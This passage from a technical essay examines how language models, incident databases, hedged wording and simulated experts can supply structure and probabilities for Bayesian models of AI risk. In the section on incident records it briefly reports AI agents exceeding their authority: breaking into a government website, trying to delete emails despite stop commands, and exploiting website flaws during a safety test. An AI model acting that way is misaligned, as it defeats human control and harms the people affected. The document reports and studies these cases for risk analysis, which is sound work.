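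A person and Gemini 2.5 Pro each drew a causal map of a single paragraph about false statements by chatbots. The person found four variables and five arrows, while Gemini found five variables and six arrows. For the variables they had in common, both maps settled into the same two-step cycle. The person named one variable "ChatGPT Citations", and Gemini named its counterpart "Lack of Citations". Merging the two without reversing the signs of one variable's arrows would turn that variable's effects into their opposites.

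Two language models given the same instructions agreed much less on a whole newspaper article. Gemini found 15 variables and GPT-4.1 found 20. The combined map had 24, so the two models had only 11 in common.

Long documents raise the further problem of where to cut them. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, split an essay by Graham Allison on the danger of war between the United States and China into pieces. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted a map from each piece, and then merged variables by removing duplicates, grouping the rest by theme, and combining those within a theme that expressed the same idea. The size of the final map depended heavily on the number of pieces:

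| Pieces | Variables before merging | Variables after merging | Arrows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 | 19 | 23 |
| 8 | 52 | 25 | 29 |
| 16 | 75 | 28 | 42 |

Overlapping pieces, which help when a cause and its effect are some paragraphs apart, gave a similar pattern, with 32 variables and 49 arrows from 15 pieces. Panda and colleagues conclude that smaller pieces let the language model capture more information. That may be right, but they didn't compare these maps with one made by a person, so some of the extra variables could be finer divisions of the same ideas. The map tripled in size while Allison's argument stayed the same, so how the text is divided would greatly change the work of an analyst who has to fill in probability tables.

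To join the maps, Panda and colleagues average the weights of each arrow, counting it as zero wherever a piece doesn't mention it. An arrow with a weight of 0.9 in one piece ends up at 0.3 if there are three pieces, and at 0.06 if there are 16. An author who makes a point clearly but only once therefore influences the map less than one who repeats it. If one piece gives an arrow a weight of 0.8 and another gives it −0.8, they average to zero, the same as for a link that neither mentions, so the map loses the disagreement, which would have been more useful for a risk model.

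In the demonstration, seven of eight maps predicted war if the rising power's ambition remains unchecked. All eight came from one essay by Allison on the danger of war. Three were maps of overlapping pieces of the essay, and a fourth was their average. Three more were calculated from these with a matrix formula modelled on Bayes' rule, and the last was the average of those three. Their agreement is therefore evidence about what Allison argues but adds nothing to his evidence about the world.

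*Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) describes another check, which is to turn a map into text and rebuild the map from that text. If the rebuilt map matches the original, the text preserved the map, but the map could still misrepresent the source document.

### What larger tests of extraction suggest

Accuracy figures from neighbouring tasks give some idea of what to expect from causal extraction. *Analysis of results in the ML research field* tested how well a language model could find the limitations of research papers, using answers that people had verified. The paper is useful here because it separates what authors state from what they imply.

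| Limitations | Recall | Precision | F1 (calculated from these) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated explicitly | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Implied, in papers without a section on limitations | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Causal claims are probably harder to extract, since the system has to find two variables and determine which one causes the other. Meyer reports the same weakness in AMTAIR, which does well on explicit causal claims but poorly on implied ones.

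Macnamara (2026) discusses a much larger test by Jansen and colleagues, in which eight language models extracted data from thousands of studies. Together they took less than an hour to do work that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. Their accuracy was high for some variables and low for others, so an analyst couldn't tell from an average score which entries to trust. Macnamara also warns that repeatedly revising the instructions may make the language model's coding less independent. This warning applies to AMTAIR, whose extraction prompts Meyer refined extensively. He worried that he had built his own intuitions into the system, which was one reason he wanted other people to make networks by hand.

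Errors in single arrows compound along a path. A system that finds each arrow 80% of the time, independently, will recover all of a five-arrow path only 33% of the time. One missing arrow can disconnect a cause from the catastrophe, and the network will then show that a policy aimed at that cause has no effect.

Wrong arrows take much less work to find than missing ones. If a system attaches a quotation to each arrow, a person can check 100 arrows by reading 100 short passages. Someone has to read the whole document to find the arrows that the system missed.

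## Extracting events and frequencies from news and incident records

Authors' arguments supply a Bayesian network's arrows but few of its probabilities. News stories and incident records describe events that have happened, so they seem a better source of probabilities, but an analyst can count only the reports directly and needs several more steps to estimate how often an event occurs.

### How a news story becomes a data point

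The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models do most of the work:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into an "event", and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
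2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another language model reads three of the articles and codes the country, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, and other details.
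5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

By 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Some aren't events in the ordinary sense. One hazard is a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and another is Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres. Among the incidents, a forged £154 million takeover bid counts the same as an AI assistant deleting a professor's lecture notes, which turned out to be recoverable.

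The monitor can also count an event more than once, because it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website in June 2026. The monitor has an incident about this breach dated 10 November, because the prime minister had just announced an AI regulator in response. If the monitor also recorded the breach when it first became news, it counted the breach twice.

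Duplicates can distort proportions as well as totals, since severe events attract more coverage. Suppose ten severe incidents get 20 articles each and 90 minor incidents get one each, and the software mistakes one in ten follow-up articles for a new event. The 190 follow-ups produce 19 false severe incidents. Severe incidents then appear to make up 29 of 119 events, or 24%, when the true share is 10%.

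### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses, relies on submissions and human editors. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The amount of harm recorded under one number can vary widely. Incident 1585 covers Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users. Incidents 1515 and 1516 both concern AI-generated videos of Kosovo voters at airports, one set supporting the politician Albin Kurti and the other opposing him. An editor could reasonably have combined the two Kosovo incidents or split the Discord case into thousands.

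The editors' interests also affect the totals. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November 2025 and January 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters among the new entries as measures of how often harms occur. Some entries concern old events, and some come from deliberate searches. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local news. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence operations are about Kosovo.

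*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to save editors time by linking each new report to related incidents already in the database. A related incident may be a different event with similar causes and harms, which the database calls a variant. An analyst estimating a frequency should count a variant as a separate event, but should not count a second report of the same event.

### How well language models agree with people

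Researchers at MIT use language models to code the database's incidents by severity, cause, type of risk, and risk level under the EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI from minimal to unacceptable risk. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares the codes from eight language models with those from two people, who coded ten incidents independently and then settled their differences. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

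The two people's agreement score was only 0.31 on severity, which a risk calculation depends on heavily, and 0.56 on the legal risk level. Four of the eight language models scored below zero on the legal level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on every scheme. However, the researchers developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. They plan to check this on incidents they have set aside.

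The human level is also easy to reach. Suppose two people agree on six incidents out of ten and settle each of the other four by adopting one person's answer. The two people will then match an average of eight agreed answers each. A language model that matches six has reached the "human" level of six but is less accurate than the average reviewer.

Larger tests exist for other kinds of coding. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo coded how organisations responded to 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, another public archive. On a sample of 200, it matched human labels 87% of the time for the action taken and 79% for the people or organisations involved.

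*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) used a vote among three language models to categorize each of 6,639 incidents. If each model is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't improve accuracy if the models all misread the same stories.

### The precedent of conflict data

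Political scientists used software to code events from news long before language models could. Two large collections, GDELT and ICEWS, record who did what to whom, such as one government threatening another. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) describes how the volume of news distorts such data by adding false events and duplicates. The number of events in GDELT grew exponentially along with the number of stories. ICEWS largely avoided this after 2001, but at the time nobody had published an evaluation of its accuracy.

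Event datasets with similar totals can still differ in their daily counts. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) compared ICEWS with another automated collection, Phoenix, from June 2014 to late 2015. The two had a similar number of events overall, but their daily totals had a correlation of only 0.31, partly because Phoenix was still unstable and the two programs applied the categories of their shared coding scheme slightly differently.

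People find this coding hard too. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023) reports that coders in ICBe, a project on international crises, agreed on average only about 60% of the time, even though they worked from carefully edited summaries written by experts. Their agreement passed 80% only on whether an event had happened at all. *ICBeLLM* (2024) used language models for the same task and recovered about 72% of the human codings, which is comparable to the agreement between experts. A modeller can therefore trust a count of events more than a count by type or cause.

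An audit of recorded events can miss events that never entered the database. In the audit in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025), a language model and human coders put events between countries in the same broad category 79% of the time. Annual scores for how friendly or hostile two countries were had a correlation of 0.80 between the model and the human coders, compared with 0.76 between human coders. But the audit left out pairs of countries in years with no recorded events, so it provides little evidence about how many events are missing from the database.

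### Probabilities from AI incident news

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) turned stories from the OECD's monitor into a model that a computer can query. They drew up a vocabulary from the EU AI Act, an MIT list of AI hazards, and a framework that climate scientists use to describe risk. A language model uses this vocabulary to record the AI system in each story, its purpose, who deployed it, who was at risk, the hazard, and what led to it. In their sample entry, a human resources department screens job applicants with a scoring model, which rejects candidates because annotation errors led to poor training.

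They tested three small language models on 100 hand-annotated stories and chose gemma3 for its precision and the quality of its explanations. The precision scores are in an online repository, not in the paper, which also doesn't give the number of stories used for the final model. A person must check for duplicates and review the extracted terms. A script then converts the terms into ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities.

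The proof of concept shows that a user can ask which hazards involve a given AI system, trace what led to them, and set warnings. For facial recognition, it returns these probabilities:

| Risk level under the EU AI Act | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | 0.333 |
| High | 0.167 |
| Limited | 0.167 |
| Minimal | 0.333 |

These are shares of the reports about facial recognition, not chances of harm. They could come from as few as six reports, split two, one, one and two. With so few reports, the long-run share of "unacceptable" reports could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The model issues a warning when the share of "unacceptable" reports in the data reaches 30%, so recoding one of the six could cancel the warning.

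ProbLog also treats separately listed facts as independent. If the model lists the four levels that way, as its output suggests, there is an 11% chance that facial recognition is both unacceptable and minimal, and a 31% chance that it has no level. A Bayesian network would avoid this by using one node with four states.

Fumagalli and colleagues label their formula for links between variables as the probability of the source given the target, but they divide by the number of reports that mention the source, which gives the probability of the target given the source. Suppose 40 reports mention poor training (the source), 100 mention wrongful rejections (the target), and 20 mention both. The formula gives 20/40, or 50%, but the probability of the source given the target is 20/100, or 20%.

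Even a correctly labelled share leaves out the AI systems that caused no harm, which rarely make the news. Suppose 10,000 systems are in use and reports cover 100 harmful ones, 30 of them poorly trained. If 1,000 of all the systems are poorly trained, 3% of these cause harm, compared with 0.8% of the others. If 5,000 are poorly trained, the figures are 0.6% and 1.4%. The same reports are therefore consistent with poorly trained systems causing harm either more or less often than the others. To fill in a conditional probability table, the modeller also needs to know how many systems of each kind are in use.

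### Why a count of reports is not a frequency

Most harmful incidents never reach a database, and severe ones are more likely to do so than minor ones. Suppose the true numbers are as follows:

| | Severe | Minor | Severe share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Probability of a report | 80% | 5% | |
| Reports | 8 | 50 | 14% |

An analyst who used the reports directly would make severe incidents look 14 times as common, relative to the total, as they are.

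Trends can mislead in the same way. In a TIME article about AI's potential to cause harm, Booth (2026) cites a 50% annual rise in reported AI incidents from 2022 to 2024. If the probability that an incident is reported rose from 5% to 7.5% in a year, reports would rise by 50% with no change in the number of incidents. The OECD observes that AI incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

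### Adding a reporting node

A Bayesian network can represent this bias with a node for whether anyone reports an incident. Its parents are whatever affects the chance of a report, such as severity, country and the fame of the company. Every entry in a database has this node set to "yes", so the analyst has to work back from the reported cases to all cases. With severity as the only parent, this means dividing each count by its reporting rate:

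8 / 0.8 = 10 severe incidents, and 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 minor ones

Giving the node more parents also reveals false patterns caused by "explaining away". For example, if the news covers obscure companies' failures only when they are severe, those companies will look more dangerous in the database than famous ones.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated reporting rates. If the rate for minor incidents is somewhere between 2% and 10%, the 50 reports could represent 500 to 2,500 incidents. The reports can't narrow this range, because many incidents with a low reporting rate can produce the same count as fewer incidents with a high one. If a country's local news never reaches the database, its count is zero and remains zero after dividing by any reporting rate.

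The analyst therefore needs evidence from outside the database, such as a complete record of incidents in a small part of the field. According to the AI Incident Database, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same functions as incident reports. If a company logged 400 minor failures in a year and ten reached the news, the reporting rate for such failures would be 2.5%. But companies have legal reasons to keep these logs private, and one company's rate may not apply to others.

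Another option is to estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two lists, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. If one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 are in both, the second contains 12/60, or a fifth, of the first's incidents. If the lists are independent, the second's 40 incidents are also about a fifth of the total, which is therefore about 200. Databases compiled from the same newspapers will overlap more, and with 30 incidents in common the estimate would fall to 80. Court records or a survey of victims would make a better second list.

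Reporting delays are easier to correct for. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a chart of how long incidents take to appear in the news. If 60% of the incidents that are ever reported are reported within a year, a count of 90 after one year can be scaled up to an estimated final total of 150. This estimate still leaves out incidents that are never reported.

Reporting rates also change when reporting rules change. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists design choices that include who must report, whether near misses count, how regulators enforce reporting, and whether people who report can stay anonymous. Australia's planned regulator will require companies to report incidents quickly, so the number of recorded incidents there will probably rise even if harm doesn't.

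Coding errors need a separate correction. If a language model assigns the wrong severity to 10% of the 58 reports in the example, it will label about 12 as severe instead of 8. Dividing by 0.8 then gives 15 severe incidents instead of 10. *PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extracts the same factors from news several times and treats the answers as noisy measurements of a hidden true state. In a Bayesian network, the true severity and the coded severity would be separate nodes. The modeller still needs some human-checked cases, because a language model can make the same mistake every time.

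### What incident records can inform

Incident records are most useful for events that happen often, including the early steps of a catastrophe. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI* describes work by Madsen and colleagues, who used US Coast Guard records from 2007 to 2022 to show that near misses help predict accidents at sea. In an AI near miss in February 2026, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. In another, in October, agents in a safety test tried to exploit flaws in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. If corrected for how often they are reported, such cases could help estimate how often agents exceed their authority, an early step in many loss-of-control scenarios.

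Even the early steps of cyber attacks may be hard to count. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual public lists of software vulnerabilities don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it.

Records alone can't establish the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. After five years without one, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still about 0.6 a year, which rules out very little. Counting near misses doesn't lower this limit by itself. If there were 200 near misses a year and none of the 1,000 led to a catastrophe, the probability of a near miss becoming one could still be as high as 0.3%, which at 200 near misses a year again gives a limit of 0.6 catastrophes a year. To lower the limit, the modeller needs evidence about the steps between the near miss and the catastrophe, such as how often a second safeguard stops an agent that has escaped the first.

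A database search for a catastrophe can return entries that don't record one. *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, concerns a study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. That figure might inform a node for what an AI system would recommend in a crisis, but it isn't evidence of how often governments would ask for such a recommendation or follow it.

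## Turning words and language-model judgements into probabilities

Arguments and incident records don't provide values for many entries in a conditional probability table. For these, an analyst can use a figure stated in a text, convert a word such as "likely" into a number, or ask a language model for an estimate, as one would ask an expert.

### Figures stated in a text

Even when a text gives a numerical probability, the analyst has to work out exactly what it refers to. Suppose a report gives a 10% chance of a serious breach within five years, and the network covers one year. If the risk is the same every year, the right entry is 2.1%. Entering 10% would imply a five-year risk of 41%.

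The condition attached to an estimate is easier to overlook than its date. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models repeat a ransomware study for which SaferAI had recruited nine human experts. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays, and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. One question asked how AI would change the size of the payment. In both panels, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing (30% of $550,000). A network that multiplied this figure by 30% again would give an expected payment per successful attack of $49,500 instead of $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, estimates from GPT-5.1, one of the two language models, stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

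Repeated figures may also come from a single source. If five reports give the same 30% and four of them copied it from the fifth, the analyst should count them as one piece of evidence.

### Hedged words

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The two people who turned Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper into a network by hand also interpreted its wording differently, with probabilities up to 30 percentage points apart.

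US intelligence agencies now use a fixed scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so an event with a probability of 60% is "likely" on the American intelligence scale but not on the panel's. An author who never saw either scale may have meant something else, and neither scale defines "could" or "may", which are common in writing about AI risk.

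Even when an author follows the scale, its wide ranges can leave a conclusion very uncertain. If each of four steps in an argument is "likely" given the one before, the probability of all four is anywhere from 9% to 41%. The scale is also little use for catastrophes, because a risk of one in 100,000 is far below its lowest range.

The analyst can run the network with "likely" at 55% and again at 80%, and needs to settle on one number only if the choice affects the decision. In that case, the analyst has a reason to ask the author what "likely" meant.

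A language model can do the conversion automatically, as AMTAIR does, but there is little evidence on how well this works. In *LLM-BI*, Huang (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 a few hedged beliefs about a straight line and asked for a probability distribution for each. One belief was that the slope was almost certainly positive, probably around 1.5 or 2, and very unlikely to exceed 10. In the reported run, Gemini chose a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. In an earlier run, it had chosen an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and declines from there. Huang considers both appropriate, but the chance that the slope is below 0.5 is 7% under the bell curve and 22% under the exponential, a threefold difference from the same sentence.

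This made no practical difference to Huang's results, because he had 100 data points. The final estimate of the slope was 1.83 with either Gemini's distributions or deliberately vague ones (the true value was 1.8). The test shows that Gemini's output was usable, but gives little evidence of whether it was good. With no data, the choice between the two curves would have determined the estimate.

### A language model as a substitute expert

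When a text has neither a number nor a usable word, the analyst can ask a language model for an estimate. Murray and colleagues describe SaferAI's procedure, in which the model first explains what an AI system able to solve a given benchmark task could do. It then sets the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, checks its first answer for over- and underconfidence, and considers what the answer would imply in practice. It does this in the role of five invented specialists, such as a "red team operator" who tests the defences of large companies.

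To put an estimate into the network, the software needs a whole distribution. The ends of a range serve as quantiles, which are values that the true figure has a stated chance of falling below. For probabilities, SaferAI fits a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β:

density at p ∝ p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

When α and β are both above 1, the curve peaks at (α − 1) / (α + β − 2). Its mean is α / (α + β).

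Suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, and the expert is 85% confident that the true value lies between 20% and 50%. The software searches for a curve that peaks at 30% and has 85% of its area in that range. It finds α = 7 and β = 15, which give a mean of 32%. With only two parameters, the curve can't also be adjusted to match how the expert would divide the remaining 15%. The expert may have meant it to be split evenly between the two ends, but this curve puts 11% below the range and 4% above it.

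The Beta distribution also makes it easy to add data. The software adds 1 to α for each observed success and 1 to β for each failure. If attackers succeed in 20 of 100 recorded attempts, α becomes 27 and β becomes 95, and the mean drops from 32% to 22%. The mean now depends mostly on the records rather than the expert's guess. If nobody has observed an attempt, the mean stays at 32%, however poor that guess was.

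In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) tested language models in the easier situation, where data arrive later. They built simple models that predict an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements, such as a diagnosis from a patient's test results. For each weight, they asked a language model for a mean and a standard deviation. They repeated the request with 100 rewordings of the task and combined the answers into one prior, the distribution a statistician starts from before seeing data. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on one artificial dataset and five medical ones.

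The most informative result comes from a private dataset that the language models couldn't have memorised. It contains sensor readings from the homes of 78 people with dementia, with 371 days labelled by urine test for urinary tract infection. The priors from all three language models gave more accurate predictions than a vague prior, however many labelled days were available. With them, the predictor reached the same peak accuracy about 220 days earlier in the study. On heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the vague prior, which didn't improve predictions but was better than a confident, wrong prior.

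Capstick and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make predictions directly, and found that the weights implied by those predictions differed from the weights it had stated when asked. After seeing examples, it behaved like a linear model on only two of the datasets, and it updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires on only one of those. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, but the result is a reason to ask a language model only for the inputs and leave the calculation to the Bayesian network.

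Capstick and colleagues mention that Selby and colleagues evaluated language models' estimates of the correlation between a measurement and an outcome. Huang mentions that Nafar and colleagues had a language model fill in the conditional probability tables of a Bayesian network whose arrows were already fixed. The second task is closer to what a risk modeller needs.

### Agreement with people

A language model can give the same wrong answer every time, and it can agree with human experts who are wrong. Most published tests on AI risk measure consistency or agreement, because nobody knows the true values.

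SaferAI's team ran four tests before relying on experts simulated by a language model. Quarks and colleagues report the tests in full, and Murray and colleagues summarise them. Three tests checked whether the answers were consistent with each other or resembled people's answers. The estimated help to attackers rose with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could solve, responded sensibly to stronger attackers and stronger defences, and followed a trend that matched one of two groups of human experts. Only the remaining test used recorded facts. The language model could tell to some extent, from descriptions of the Cybench puzzles, which ones had taken human teams longest. SaferAI also checked consistency by describing the same AI systems by their scores on Cybench and then on BountyBench, and the two sets of estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

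Murray and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates with those of SaferAI's nine human experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. Such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so if three quantities were each 30% too low, the expected loss would be 66% too low. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the people did, which may reflect their shared source more than real certainty.

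Lorenz and Fritz repeated this study with panels of five simulated experts, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their panels' estimates were also close to the human medians for probabilities but differed for counts. Opus 4.1 erred in the other direction, estimating larger increases than the human experts expected from the most capable AI. The number of attackers is one of the four factors in SaferAI's formula, so a modeller could get a high or a low estimate of total risk depending on which of the same company's language models they chose.

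They also repeated the earlier study based on Cybench alone, which asked how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with AI help. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance without AI. People had answered in two separate groups, whose estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was 5 points from the more worried group, and Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from it, mostly above. Both language models were therefore closer to one group of people than the two groups were to each other, although that is an easy standard to meet. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, which reports the original study, attributes the human disagreement to the difficulty of inferring real malware skills from puzzle scores. Participants also had to consider whether the imagined AI could solve a puzzle once or consistently.

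An analyst can change one thing and run simulated experts again, an option that human panels don't offer. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a 2019 study in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When they added observations published since then, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. An analyst can also read the stated reasons, which is how Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake about ransom payments. But reasons are a weak check on the numbers. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons given by people and language models in the ransomware study into 11 patterns, which explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained.

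### Accuracy where the answer is known

Lorenz and Fritz needed questions with recorded answers to test accuracy, so they used AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked simulated experts to estimate it from the others.

| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 (percentage points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
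| Average error from guessing the mean of the other agents | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Correlation with the true scores, names and descriptions hidden | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Correlation, names and descriptions given | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The BountyBench correlations are calculated within each type of task. Across all three types, GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.97, but much of that comes from predicting which types are easier. The negative correlations arise because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a guess near that average tends to be too low when the hidden score is high.

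This is evidence of accuracy, and two freely downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the accuracy, since BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the two main models' training data ended. An early version of Cybench came out before then, so its result is weaker evidence.

Most of the improvement in the table appeared when the simulated experts learned the agents' names, while a description of the benchmark alone barely helped. The experts were using what they knew about familiar AI systems to place the missing score among the listed ones. On CyberGym, the largest errors occurred when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent on the list, so the experts had to estimate a score higher than any they had seen. No comparable list of similar events exists for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

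The ranges were much worse than the best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A modeller who treats such ranges as 90% intervals will greatly understate the uncertainty in the result.

### Causal effects and arrows

Some networks use continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no variables. Their parameters are effect sizes, meaning how much a variable changes when a parent rises by one unit. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can supply these effect sizes. The researchers took seven published networks on subjects such as food security, stock prices and soil liquefaction. They gave the language model each variable with its parents, units and plausible range, asked it to write an equation for the variable, and compared its numbers with the published ones. They ran each of four models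 25 times on every network, with the randomness setting at zero.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each came closest to the published effects on three networks, and Llama 3.3 70B on one. All three gave noticeably different answers from run to run despite the zero setting. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was almost perfectly consistent on the six networks it completed, but was the least accurate on five of them. In all 25 runs on a network about cachexia, a wasting disease, it got the lowest possible score for ranking the effects. Repeating a question can therefore reveal uncertainty in a model's answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

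Yamaoka and colleagues then added false arrows one at a time to a network about household spending. Estimates from three of the four models became less accurate, which matters if the arrows come from an imperfect extraction. GPT-5.4's estimates became more accurate with each one. Since a false arrow provides no information about the true effects, GPT-5.4's first answers may have depended on irrelevant details of the question. Changing units from micromoles to nanomoles also sometimes improved the results, although it changed nothing about the disease. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using such estimates for real medical decisions.

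Language models do better at identifying an arrow's direction. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) combined language models' judgements with statistical algorithms that learn a network's structure from data. They used 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables, and generated 10,000 artificial cases from each for the algorithms. Small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received just the variables' names, either alone or with short descriptions. For each suspected arrow, the models gave a probability that it exists and a confidence in its direction.

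The next step averages the probabilities from the two sources. Suppose the language models give an arrow from A to B a probability of 72%, the reverse arrow 18%, and no arrow 10%. The algorithms always find a link, but point it from A to B 40% of the time and from B to A 60% of the time. The averages are 56% for A to B, 39% for B to A and 5% for no arrow, so the combined graph has an arrow from A to B.

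| | Data only | Language models only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of true arrows found | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Correct direction, among the true arrows found | 77% | 96% | not stated |
| Average F1 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Data often can't determine an arrow's direction, as in the earlier example of haste and safeguards. A language model can help because its training text includes causal information, such as that infections cause coughs. The combined graph beat the better of its two sources on 22 of the 26 networks.

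These networks are public, so the language models might have memorised them. To limit this, Kitson and Constantinou disguised the names. In the Asia network, a famous textbook example about lung disease, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel", and the subject became "respiratory_diagnosis". But another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the disguises after seeing the true network, so its descriptions could have hinted at the structure. Claude Opus 4.5 later rated how recognisable each network still was and how much the wording revealed the answer. Neither rating had a clear relationship with the benefit from combining the sources. With only 26 networks, though, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed, and Kitson and Constantinou say they can't rule out recognition.

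Of the false arrows that the language models proposed, 31% linked a cause directly to an effect that it influences only through other variables, and 30% linked two effects of a common cause. Arrows of the second kind would mislead a policymaker, because acting on one effect does not change the other. Kitson and Constantinou warn that they did not check whether arrows with a stated probability of 90% exist 90% of the time. A modeller of AI catastrophes does not have 10,000 cases, so the figures in the middle column are the relevant ones.

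### From forecasting to unprecedented events

Forecasting is another way to test language models, because their predictions can be checked against what happens. Lorenz and Fritz cite two 2024 studies. Halawi and colleagues found that language models that search for relevant information approach the accuracy of a crowd of human forecasters, and Schoenegger and colleagues found much the same when they averaged the forecasts of several models. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the best ones are probably more accurate now.

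A good forecaster of elections or prices may still be a poor judge of catastrophes. Forecasters can score themselves on hundreds of ordinary questions within a year, but a short record without a catastrophe is consistent with very different estimates of how likely one is, as it was for early nuclear reactors.

Many entries in a Bayesian network are harder still to score, because they depend on conditions that may never hold. For example, a network may need the probability of an incident if regulators require audits and developers stop competing. That estimate can't be tested until both happen. Lorenz and Fritz add that any single outcome is consistent with a wide range of underlying probabilities.

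The limited evidence suggests that skill declines as questions move away from experience. In the ice-sheet study, simulated experts were closer to human experts on near-term questions, but they still put the contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 mm, compared with a human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The human experts also became less certain, so this weakness isn't limited to language models. Forecasting skill is therefore a better reason to trust an estimate of how often criminals will try a known attack than an estimate of what happens after a new kind of AI system escapes control.

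### AI systems estimating the risk of AI

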